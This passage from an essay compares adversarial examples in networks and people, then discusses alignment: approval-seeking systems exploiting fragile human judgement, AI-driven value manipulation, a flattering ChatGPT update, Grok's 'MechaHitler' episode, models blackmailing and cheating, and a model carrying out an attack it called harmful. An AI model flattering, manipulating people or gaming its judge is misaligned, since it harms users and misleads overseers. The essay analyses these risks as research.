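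However, the error is systematic, and people can understand and reproduce it, which makes it more like the hollow mask than the pattern on the panda. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. Such a method would work in nearly every normal game, just as the assumption that faces are convex works for people. The transformer's defeat means that convolutional networks alone are probably not to blame, but several designs could still learn the same faulty method. On this account, KataGo's concept of a safe group is roughly right but fails in some cases.

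The comparison with people is also uneven. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years without finding the trick, so a weakness can go unnoticed through a lot of ordinary play. Human players may have similar weaknesses, and nobody can hold a champion's mind fixed and train an adversary against it for millions of games. A person who lost to the ring trick would also start to learn from the defeat, while the copy of KataGo under attack could not change.

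But KataGo's developers did train it against this trick. Tseng and colleagues report that the rings differed from one attack to the next in size, location and the stones inside them. To people, these differences are subtle, and every version is about equally easy to stop. A novice who has heard the trick explained once can defend against it. The retrained programs defeated the rings they had practised on but kept losing to new ones, as if each were a separate danger. If KataGo had an imperfect concept of a safe group, correcting it on a few rings should improve its play against all of them. So far, it has improved mainly against the ones it trained on.

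## What would a fair comparison require?

In experiments on pictures, attackers have the same advantage over networks that the adversary had over KataGo. An attacker can compute a network's gradient, query the network millions of times, and start again on an identical copy after each failed attempt. An attacker can't compute a person's gradient, and people answer differently from one trial to the next, remember earlier pictures and get tired.

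Reznik and colleagues ran at least 2,688 searches to make their 1,008 pictures. Each search could try up to 11,000 candidates, or nearly 30 million in all. Their participants made 10,080 judgements of the finished pictures, at roughly six seconds each. At that pace, one person would need more than five years of nonstop work to judge every candidate the searches could have tried.

Noise in people's answers also makes a fair comparison harder. Suppose a change to a picture raises the chance that someone answers "cat" from 50% to 51%. An experimenter can read a shift of that size from a network's output after running it once on each version. With a person, the experimenter would need about 20,000 answers to each version before the shift was even twice as large as the typical effect of chance.

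### A weakness nobody can search for

Kriegeskorte (2015) suggested in *Deep Neural Networks* that each brain may have adversarial examples of its own. A picture could exploit the peculiarities of one person's visual system and have no effect on anyone else. To design it the way attackers design pictures for networks, someone would need full knowledge of the connections in that person's brain, which no existing technique provides. They would also have to hold the picture steady on the person's retina. Vision only has to work well under natural conditions, so nothing would have protected people against such sabotage.

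Kriegeskorte argues that we should expect such weaknesses because any system that learns from a limited number of examples has to handle new cases using assumptions that are never perfect. Since the space of possible pictures is so large, it then seems inevitable that someone with enough access could find errors. This is plausible, but we can't infer from it how large the changes would have to be. The argument is consistent with both a network that fails after a change of L2 length 1 and a brain that fails only after a change of length 30.

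A sceptic can reply that a weakness nobody can look for is not evidence of anything. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* takes roughly this position. Only networks are known to have adversarial examples, and the paper counts this as a substantial difference between networks and people.

I think the lack of known human adversarial examples is weaker evidence than the sceptic supposes, because we have no good way to search for them. But the human-error reply depends on errors that people actually make, and Kriegeskorte's suggestion only describes a possible weakness.

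Kriegeskorte also explains that if a picture fooled only the network it was made for, we could dismiss the error as a quirk of that network. Attacks often transfer to other networks, but he notes that they are much less effective against a network trained on other pictures. He infers that the weaknesses come largely from the training pictures and partly from the kind of arithmetic that networks do.

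A comparison could look at the weaknesses of a single system or at the weaknesses that systems of its kind share. Only the second comparison is possible at present, because experimenters can design attacks on people only by using a model as a stand-in. To make the comparison fair, they should use a stand-in to design attacks on the network too. Gaziv and colleagues did this when they compared people with a second network that had played no part in designing the attack.

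### Knowing something and showing it

Even with equal access, a comparison is unfair if the test itself favours one side. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense. Babies clumsily drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they reveal some knowledge of it by staring longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.

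A better test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To avoid that problem, researchers brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract was not the main obstacle.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Experimenters can impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

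Eyesight is the obvious human limit. A network receives exact pixel values, while people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. If a change is too faint for the eye to register, the parts of the brain that recognise objects never receive it, so people's indifference to it isn't evidence about their concepts. This is why Elsayed and colleagues put a blurring layer in front of their networks in 2018. Firestone credits that layer with producing attacks that fool people too, but the attack also pooled ten networks and made unusually large changes, so it isn't clear how much the blur contributed. Poor eyesight could explain why people ignore the pattern on the panda, but not why that pattern outweighs everything else in the picture for a network.

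The main limit on the machine's side is that it must choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone imposed the same limit on people when they asked them to label the fooling images. Firestone suggests also letting people rank several labels. Classifiers rank all of theirs, and researchers often count a network as correct if the right label is among its top few, whereas people usually get one answer. Asked to label Michelangelo's *David*, one person might say "man" and another "marble", and each might give the other's answer second. Many networks label a certain picture of a teapot "golf ball". If people also rank "golf ball" high, the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

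Firestone illustrates the third approach with research on small patches of photographs. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but usually fail if the patch is any smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, which looked like a fundamental difference. However, the experimenters had used people to select the patches. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues selected patches for a network instead, its accuracy dropped just as abruptly (*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, 2020).

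The Müller-Lyer figure is famous because it fools people, and an attacker keeps an adversarial example because it fools a network, so it is no surprise that each works best on the side it was chosen to fool. A fair comparison would test people and networks by searching with similar effort for the pictures that best fool each. Firestone concedes, though, that if different patches are needed to fool people and networks, the two must be using different features. He considers that difference fairly superficial, but it may be the one that matters for whether a network has our concept of an aeroplane.

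The distinction between performance and competence is also easy to abuse, because anyone can blame any failure on an unnamed limit. To guard against this, researchers can name the limit, remove it, and see whether the difference shrinks. In Firestone's example of a difference that survived, nine networks stayed near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed about six examples, while the best network had not learned the rule after a million. Blurred vision and missing labels could not explain that. But Firestone mentions that Funke and colleagues found a network design that could do the task, though inefficiently. A difference that survives a fair test therefore applies to the networks tested, and later ones may not share it.

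### Asking an easier question

Lepori and Firestone showed how much an easier question can reveal, using garbled speech that nobody had been able to transcribe. They made 54 clips from familiar phrases such as "laughter is the best medicine", with a program that removed whatever a speech recogniser didn't use. In their first experiment, people played each clip forwards and backwards and chose which version contained English. The two versions have the same length, loudness and frequencies, so people had to go by whatever makes a sound speech-like.

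The 56 people who passed the checks on attention and sound quality were right 70.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with extra reminders about the instructions, 73 people averaged 63.8%.

Comparing 70.6% with the earlier figure of 0% would be misleading, because guessing gives 50% on a two-choice test but almost nothing on transcription. If people recognised the speech on some trials and guessed on the others, they recognised it on about 41% of trials. Hearing that a clip is speech is also much easier than understanding it. In the experiment with sums, which tested understanding, people chose the right one of two answers 64.6% of the time, or about 29% after the same correction. People had therefore understood more of the speech than the transcription test suggested, but far from all of it.

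Asking only people sensitive questions can also exaggerate their resemblance to networks. A network's label is a crude measure too, because it changes as soon as one probability overtakes another. The best remedy is to ask people and networks the same sensitive question. Veerabadran and colleagues did this in the omelette experiments, so the large gap they found between people and a network can't come from asking people a harder question.

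### Quick judgements and considered ones

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner extends his charge of anthropofabulation to comparisons of training, which he thinks undercount what people see. Networks learn from millions of pictures, while a baby supposedly learns to recognise a toy from a single encounter. But people need about 10 to 12 images a second to perceive continuous motion, and at that rate ten minutes with a toy gives a baby 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain may also replay these views during sleep, and Buckner thinks a fair count could reach tens of thousands.

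He objects that critics who cite adversarial examples compare a classifier's output, which is something like a snap judgement of what a picture looks like, with a person's considered opinion of what it is. If he is right, a fair comparison would use people who see the picture only briefly.

The timing of visual processing gives this some support. Kriegeskorte notes that the first wave of signals takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the inferior temporal cortex, where the brain recognises objects. Sharp divisions between categories seem to appear only after more than 200 milliseconds, perhaps once signals have travelled back and forth between brain areas. The standard image classifier only passes signals forward.

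The opposite objection is that brief glimpses put people at an unfair disadvantage. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that in the 2018 experiment people chose correctly between two classes only about 75% of the time to begin with. The pictures were also about 14 degrees wide, while people see best only in the central two degrees or so. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog under those conditions may not have seen the animal properly. Like the tenant's mistake about who owned the flat, such an error comes from a lack of evidence and reveals little about the person's concept of a cat.

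Wichmann and Geirhos object to only some time limits. In the experiment with cat outlines and elephant skin, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and had to respond quickly. They still judged the pictures almost entirely by shape. This counts against Lepori and Firestone's suggestion that people in a hurry might rely on texture much as networks do. People might still do so with an even shorter glimpse.

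The fair viewing time depends on the claim. A glimpse is appropriate for testing whether the first stage of human vision resembles a classifier. But the concept-divergence inference is about what people and networks count as a panda, and a person's concept shows most clearly in what they say after a good look. Mistakes that disappear with another half-second of viewing do not show that the concept is fragile. A classifier that can't take a second look also shouldn't get credit for what one might have revealed. KataGo could search for a very long time, and it still lost to the rings. Experimenters should vary the viewing time and report how the errors change.

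### A protocol, and how far past studies met it

These arguments lead to seven conditions. The table shows how far five studies of pictures met them. For Veerabadran and colleagues, it covers only the experiments with two copies of one photograph.

| Condition | Elsayed and colleagues | Zhou and Firestone | Veerabadran and colleagues | Gaziv and colleagues | Reznik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
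| People and networks judge the same pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both choose from the same answers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both face the same perturbation budgets, at several sizes | Partly, mainly one size | No | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Attacks reach both sides through surrogates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only for bystander networks |
| Viewing time varies | Partly | No | No | Only for the untargeted attack | No |
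| Systems under direct attack and bystanders have separate scores | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement between people sets the ceiling | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means only that a study met the condition, and it was reasonable for some studies not to meet every condition. Zhou and Firestone wanted to know whether people could guess a machine's label, which doesn't require a surrogate. Reznik and colleagues generated new pictures instead of altering photographs, so they had no original to measure a change against.

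No study met all seven conditions. Gaziv and colleagues came close, but some of their pictures had too few viewers to measure how much people agreed about each one. The ceiling for their targeted attack could therefore be anywhere from about 60%, if viewers split 60 to 40 on every picture, to nearly 100%, if almost all viewers agreed on each one.

Reznik and colleagues show how to estimate the ceiling. They predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine viewers, which gave 85.9%. This is a slight underestimate, because nine people are an imperfect guide to everyone else. Using the majority of all ten gave 88.1%, which is an overestimate because that majority includes the answer being predicted. The uncertainty about the ceiling was therefore small compared with the gap between networks and people.

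Combining the two designs would take fairly little work. Researchers could show each altered animal photograph to ten people, at several viewing times, and score a set of bystander networks against the same ceiling. This would show whether networks and people respond alike to small changes in individual pictures, which neither study could determine.

### An attack fitted to one person

Even an experiment that met all seven conditions would miss the weaknesses peculiar to each person's brain that Kriegeskorte had in mind. Experimenters could look for them by retraining a model every night on one person's answers, as Guo and colleagues did with the responses of a monkey's cells, but nobody seems to have tried this yet.

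Suppose a volunteer judges 1,000 pictures a day for ten days, which takes an hour and forty minutes a day at six seconds per picture. Each night the experimenters adjust an adversarially trained network to predict the volunteer's answers. They then use the network's gradient to alter new photographs towards chosen wrong answers, such as "crocodile" for a photograph of bananas. They keep to the limit of 0.01 per pixel value in some pictures and allow larger changes in others. On the last day the volunteer sees, in random order, pictures made with the network adjusted to them, with a network adjusted to another volunteer, and with the original network. The other volunteers judge all of these pictures too, and everyone can look for as long as they like.

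One of the participants should be a network, tested under the same limits as a person. The experimenters would see only the label it chose, add enough randomness to make its answers vary as much as a person's, and stop after 10,000 answers, as they would with a person. Without this control, a failure to fool people would be hard to interpret, because the method might be too weak to fool anything.

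The pictures might fool the person they were fitted to and hardly anyone else. Kriegeskorte would then have been right, and the other volunteers' answers would show that the pictures were still of bananas, not a crocodile. Blind spots specific to a single network would be much weaker evidence of an alien concept, since people with the human concept would have them too. The size of the change would show whether the network's blind spots were worse.

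If the pictures fooled the other volunteers just as often, the explanation would depend on how much the pictures were allowed to change. Large changes might have made the pictures show something else, as probably happened with many of the altered animals, but that would be hard to believe for changes of at most 0.01. If most people answered "crocodile", the crocodile conjecture would be false, and the human-error reply would have its first example of a human error that closely matches a network's.

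Third, the attack might work on the network but fail on people at the same budget. This would be better evidence than we now have that networks are more fragile than people, because the attacker would have the same access to both. In the earlier illustration, allowing for a crude test of people lowered the probability of an alien concept from 0.75 to 0.60. This result would remove much of the reason for that allowance and bring the probability back towards 0.75. Some doubt would remain, because the stand-in is itself a network, which gives the attack an advantage against another network. The experimenters could reduce that advantage by choosing a network participant whose design and training pictures differ from the stand-in's.

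Finally, the attack might fool neither the person nor the network, which would suggest that 10,000 noisy answers are too few to find a weakness in either. We could then learn almost nothing about people's concepts from their resistance in the experiment, and Kriegeskorte's suggestion would still be untested, as it was in 2015.

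## If human concepts are fragile too, is AI alignment easier or harder?

Suppose that human concepts do have hidden weaknesses that a skilled attacker could find. That would make it harder to call a network's concepts alien merely because they are fragile, but it doesn't tell us whether to feel better or worse about alignment. People have drawn both conclusions from one finding. After Guo and colleagues published their recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, a forum writer argued roughly as follows:

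1. A monkey's cells for recognising objects are about as easy to mislead as an adversarially trained network.
2. The cortex has much the same structure everywhere, whether an area deals with vision, language or planning.
3. So a person's concept of "good" is probably about as fragile as a person's concept of "dog".
4. A machine could therefore develop a concept of "good" at least as sturdy as a person's.

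The writer was pessimistic, concluding that robust values are so hard to achieve that even people don't have them. A reader asked whether the argument instead made alignment look fairly easy.

The fragility of human concepts makes alignment easier in one way and harder in another. If a machine only has to be as reliable as a person, the standard is easier to meet when people can be fooled too. But if the machine aims at whatever a person judges to be good, that same weakness makes it easier for the machine to win approval for something that isn't good.

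### From dogs to virtue

The inference from vision to values is weak, whether one concludes that alignment is easier or harder. A standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one have the same design, but because they were trained differently, faint changes to an image that fool the standard network often don't change the other's answers. So even if the cortex has a uniform design, its concepts could vary greatly in how fragile they are.

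People also learn "dog" and "good" in different ways. A child who calls a fox a dog usually discovers the mistake soon, from an adult or a closer look. Someone who misjudges an act as virtuous may never find out, which suggests that moral concepts could be more fragile. But people can think about a moral question for days and ask others, whereas they recognise a dog in a fraction of a second.

The monkey experiment also measured single recording sites. Changing a person's answer took a much larger image change than changing one site's response, so the recordings probably make the concept "dog" look more fragile than it is. "About as fragile" also has no clear meaning for values, because values have no equivalent of the L2 length used to measure image changes.

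The last step is only that a machine could have a robust concept of "good". The problem Wei Dai raised about adversarial training applies here, because the labels would have to come from people, whose judgement is in doubt.

### How close is close enough?

The hopeful reading doesn't depend on claims about the cortex, because most people behave tolerably well with whatever concepts they have. In a forum comment on whether brains count as aligned, Reese suggests that a brain that functions without causing catastrophe may already meet the standard many alignment researchers have in mind.

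Katja Grace (2022) gives a fuller version of this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). Two people would probably still disagree about some values after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went, so human values cover a range. Grace argues that if a machine's values fell within that range, letting it shape the future should be no worse on average than letting some other person do so. Incentives can keep a wider range of values in line, which is how societies deal with most people of bad character. Grace expects this wider range to be smaller for very capable machines, and acknowledges that nobody knows how close a machine's values would need to be to human values.

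This applies the idea behind the human agreement ceiling to values, and it seems right that a machine shouldn't have to agree with one person more closely than other people do. But agreement in ordinary cases wouldn't show that a machine meets that standard. The 17 adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues tested do well on ordinary photographs, but on pictures very unlike photographs, they agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

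Favourable conditions also help people behave sensibly. Most have little power, others can stop them, and their surroundings change slowly enough for habits and laws to keep up. Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, whose limits are unclear, and badly outside it. If that is right, a machine with concepts as sturdy as ours could, like a person, be harmless as a colleague but dangerous as a ruler.

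### When approval is the target

Dai explained why this fragility is worrying in two December 2018 posts, now collected on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* topic page. Dai argues that human values probably have adversarial examples, because people are also learning systems that nobody designed to handle unusual inputs. An AI could therefore do harm while sincerely trying to help. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral habits no longer apply, offer them pleasures they can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Trying to find out what people like most would in effect mean searching for the inputs on which their judgement fails.

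In the forum writer's illustration of how such a search could go wrong, a very capable system measures how strongly someone's brain responds to virtue, adjusts what the person sees and hears, keeps whatever strengthens the response, and repeats. After enough rounds, the person's surroundings feel more virtuous to them than anything they have ever encountered. To anyone else, those surroundings might not look virtuous, just as the pictures that made a monkey's cells fire hardest usually didn't look like the cells' preferred objects. The person's approval would be sincere, so asking them would not reveal the problem.

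One objection is that values can't be mistaken in the way perceptions can. We can check with a ruler that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, but if someone's values are themselves the standard, there seems to be nothing for them to get wrong. Dai answers that a person's responses to situations far outside their experience may be close to random, and that it would be odd to treat random responses as the person's real values. Looking longer can correct a mistake about a picture flashed on a screen, but taking more time helps only partly with values. If a person would reject their surroundings after a month away from them, we can say they were misled, but a system that controls those surroundings can also influence how the person reflects on them.

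For that reason Dai suggested taking guidance from idealised people, for example detailed simulations of people in a safe and familiar environment where nobody is trying to manipulate them. Such simulations would take far too much computation to run, so the AI would learn from real people as the best available evidence of what the idealised ones would decide. If the real people became corrupted, the AI would have a reason to stop following them. But it would then have to judge when people's values had become corrupted, which takes much the same judgement it was supposed to learn from them.

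Even people who haven't been manipulated may be an unsafe guide for AI. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. If those arguments succeed, an AI that matched human values perfectly would copy their defects.

### Manipulation on purpose

Dai also worries that people will use AI systems to deliberately change one another's values. Training a system to manipulate someone looks easier than training one to protect them, because success at manipulation can be measured by checking whether the person now accepts the intended view. A protective system has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that distinction.

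Sohl-Dickstein has a similar fear. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he describes looking up after two hours of scrolling through Twitter, whose algorithm only rearranges what other people have posted. He thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that could use his online history to generate video, sound and text aimed at his particular brain.

His experiments give this fear only slight support. They moved choices by two or three percentage points, and the images weren't fitted to any one viewer. The political persuasion experiments in Britain are closer to what he has in mind. In those, tailoring the arguments to the individual increased persuasion much less than training the model to persuade did. But those were conversations about politics with people who could stop and think. A system that learned from someone's reactions over several years would have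 far more information about that person, and nobody has tested one under controlled conditions.

People also have a defence that an image classifier lacks. One researcher argued to Dai that someone drawn to a strange conclusion can stop and reason about it, and may notice that something is wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but doubted that this would be enough against an attacker much more capable than a human. People already fall for cults and conspiracy theories despite having both checks.

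Another possible defence is to pool people's judgements. The forum writer wondered whether weaknesses peculiar to each person would cancel out if a system had to satisfy the median of 100 people. The geometry used earlier for the monkey's cells gives a rough estimate. If the changes that mislead different people point in unrelated directions, misleading 51 people at once takes a change about √51, or seven, times as large as misleading one. Pooling would therefore help a lot with individual weaknesses but not with shared ones. The checker shadow fools nearly everyone with a single drawing, so a panel of 100 would be as wrong about the two grey patches as one viewer.

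Something like a shared weakness has already affected an AI product. After an update in 2025, ChatGPT became extremely flattering. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, attributes this to training that rewarded the model for responses users liked, although OpenAI's rules for the model forbade flattery. Many users noticed, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It is encouraging that people saw through such a crude error, but a subtler one that they kept liking would have drawn fewer complaints.

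### Sweetness without sugar

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural one does. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant dummy egg instead of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use human examples of supernormal stimuli to argue that training does not reliably produce the goals it rewards.

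AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the book's argument. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection couldn't give them a direct desire for energy, so it favoured those who enjoyed the taste of sugar. Once people could make their own food, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Developers likewise can't install a desire to help people, so they reward an AI for behaviour that people approve of. An AI with more control over its surroundings might find that it gets the most approval by drugging people into expressing happiness. Or it might want something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

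Defenders of networks cite human susceptibility to show that a fragile system can have sound concepts, while this argument cites it as evidence that training goes wrong. The two uses are compatible because one concerns concepts and the other drives. Someone who stirs sucralose into coffee usually knows that it contains no energy and has a good concept of food, but their drive for sweetness has missed its target. The human-error reply could therefore succeed completely without refuting this argument, since an AI could have our concept of harm and still want something else. Claude Mythos 5 came close to showing this when it called an attack harmful and then carried it out.

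Whether a taste for sucralose counts as a failure depends on whose aims are the standard. Reese points out that human brains look misaligned if the goal is reproduction, but arguably well aligned if the value is the craving for sugar itself. Most people are happy to use the craving as the standard. With AI, though, humans are in the position evolution was in, and they would not be reassured by an AI that was satisfied with its own substitute for human welfare.

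The argument also assumes that such misses are hard to foresee. In a discussion of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Falk Lieder replied that a taste for ice cream and sucralose was predictable. Any creature with limited brainpower needs quick ways to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding food. Those detectors check only a few features, and only as precisely as past conditions required, so we should expect anything new that shares those features to set them off. If so, developers might be able to predict which inputs will make a trained system go wrong and keep it away from them, much as governments ban some addictive drugs.

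Erich Grunewald answered that this works for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasteries. He allowed that Lieder's account might predict that some drives will miss their targets, but not which ones. Adversarial examples fit his answer fairly well. Researchers can now be confident that a standard network has them, but they still have to run the attack to learn which faint pattern makes it label an image "gibbon".

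Hanson, an economist, objects that the argument proves too much. Our descendants will also change through selection and culture in ways we can't foresee, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to value nothing we care about and to kill anyone weaker. This counts against the claim that we can learn nothing about later goals from training, since people have inherited many of their ancestors' values. It is weaker against the narrower claim that some important drives will differ from the intended ones. The comparison could equally make someone more worried about descendants rather than less worried about AI.

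Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue against comparing AI training to evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so they think training is more like a person's upbringing. They expect a network to acquire the traits it is trained to have, just as someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

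They are probably right that evolution is a poor model of training, but the adversarial panda image shows a limit to their conclusion. Gradient descent had direct control over every parameter of that network too, yet the network behaved as its makers had trained it to on ordinary photographs and differently on slightly altered ones.

### Who would choose the worst case?

Barnett and colleagues accept that current models behave strangely when given specially designed inputs, but see no reason to expect that superintelligent AI will operate in an environment that selects its inputs adversarially. If they are right, the weaknesses of networks and people alike may hardly matter, just as the flaw in KataGo didn't matter to the enthusiasts who used it for years.

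S.K. replies with the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. S.K. attributes this to the company's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Nobody had set out to break the model. The example shows that ordinary inputs can produce bad behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether the worst possible inputs matter.

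Barnett and colleagues regard this incident, along with blackmail and cheating by other models, as evidence of human drives rather than alien ones, since Hitler was a person. This applies the same-kind claim to conduct, but it offers limited reassurance. S.K. points out that a machine with human drives might be no easier to align than a population that has to be kept from embracing Nazism.

The better answer to Barnett and colleagues is that no adversary is needed, because a system searching for a high-scoring plan selects the judge's inputs itself. Suppose a judge, human or machine, is wrong about only one plan in a million, but rates each of those above every sound plan. Someone who considers 1,000 plans has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one. A program that searches ten million plans should find about ten, and it will choose one of them, even if it has no intent to deceive, because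 it is looking for the highest score.

Barnett and colleagues would presumably reply that developers can find and correct such errors, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That has worked well for errors people notice. KataGo's developers could use the rules of Go to determine who had won, but they still had a harder time, because new versions of the ring trick kept beating a program trained against the old ones.

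### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, so that a powerful AI with all our values except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace doubts that small errors in a machine's values would be so damaging. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn from photographs generate faces with noses practically every time. Grace once saw one that was neon green goo, but such failures were rare. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a system that learns from examples makes smaller errors.

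Davis accepts this much in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, adding that language models also put English adjectives in the right order without being told the rule. But generating a typical face is a different task from finding the picture that a face detector scores highest. Searching for an image with a high "cat" score usually produced static. Critics of Grace's analogy expect the picture that a network scores as most face-like to be similarly grotesque. They think that an AI choosing plans for their goodness would also be searching for the highest score.

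Defenders answer that nobody has to build AI that way. The best image generators combine a sense of what pictures are typically like with a push towards what the user asked for, and a planning system could do the same. One way to write this is

new share of a plan ∝ usual share × e^(score / β)

where the usual share is how often people would come up with such a plan, and a smaller β means a stronger push towards high scores. Developers use a similar restraint when they train language models on human feedback.

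Suppose 1% of the plans people come up with are good and score 5, one in a million is a bad plan that the judge wrongly scores at 10, and the rest are ordinary and score 0.

| Push towards high scores | Ordinary plans | Good plans | Misjudged plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Mild (β = 1) | 40% | 59% | 0.9% |
| Twice as strong (β = 0.5) | 0.1% | 31% | 69% |

In the table, the mild push makes good plans far more common at little risk, but doubling it makes most of the plans bad. So Grace's analogy holds for systems that stay close to what people typically do, and the worry about worst-case inputs holds for systems that push hard. But developers wouldn't know how many misjudged plans there are or how highly they score, so they couldn't work out a safe value of β. They would also face pressure to push harder, because a plan much better than anything people have thought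 of is likely to look unusual too.

Faces are also an unusually easy case. People can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a face, so they catch nearly every error, and a green face is harmless. Judging whether a plan will turn out well is harder, and a single bad plan could do great harm. Learning what people value also doesn't make a system act on it. Davis calls having the right concept necessary but not sufficient for doing the right thing.

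How much fragile concepts matter depends largely on which part of a system has them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous just because others could trick it, especially if it could repair its own weaknesses. People are in roughly that position, except that they can't repair their weaknesses in this way. A fragile judge, whether a network or a person, is a bigger problem if a powerful system is searching for whatever that judge will approve.

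The same work considers the possibility that even superintelligent systems will never be fully robust. They might constantly exploit one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to alter themselves so that they can't exploit each other. It recommends looking for alignment methods that still work when some of their parts can be fooled. If people are fragile too, those methods would also have to work when their human supervisors can be fooled.
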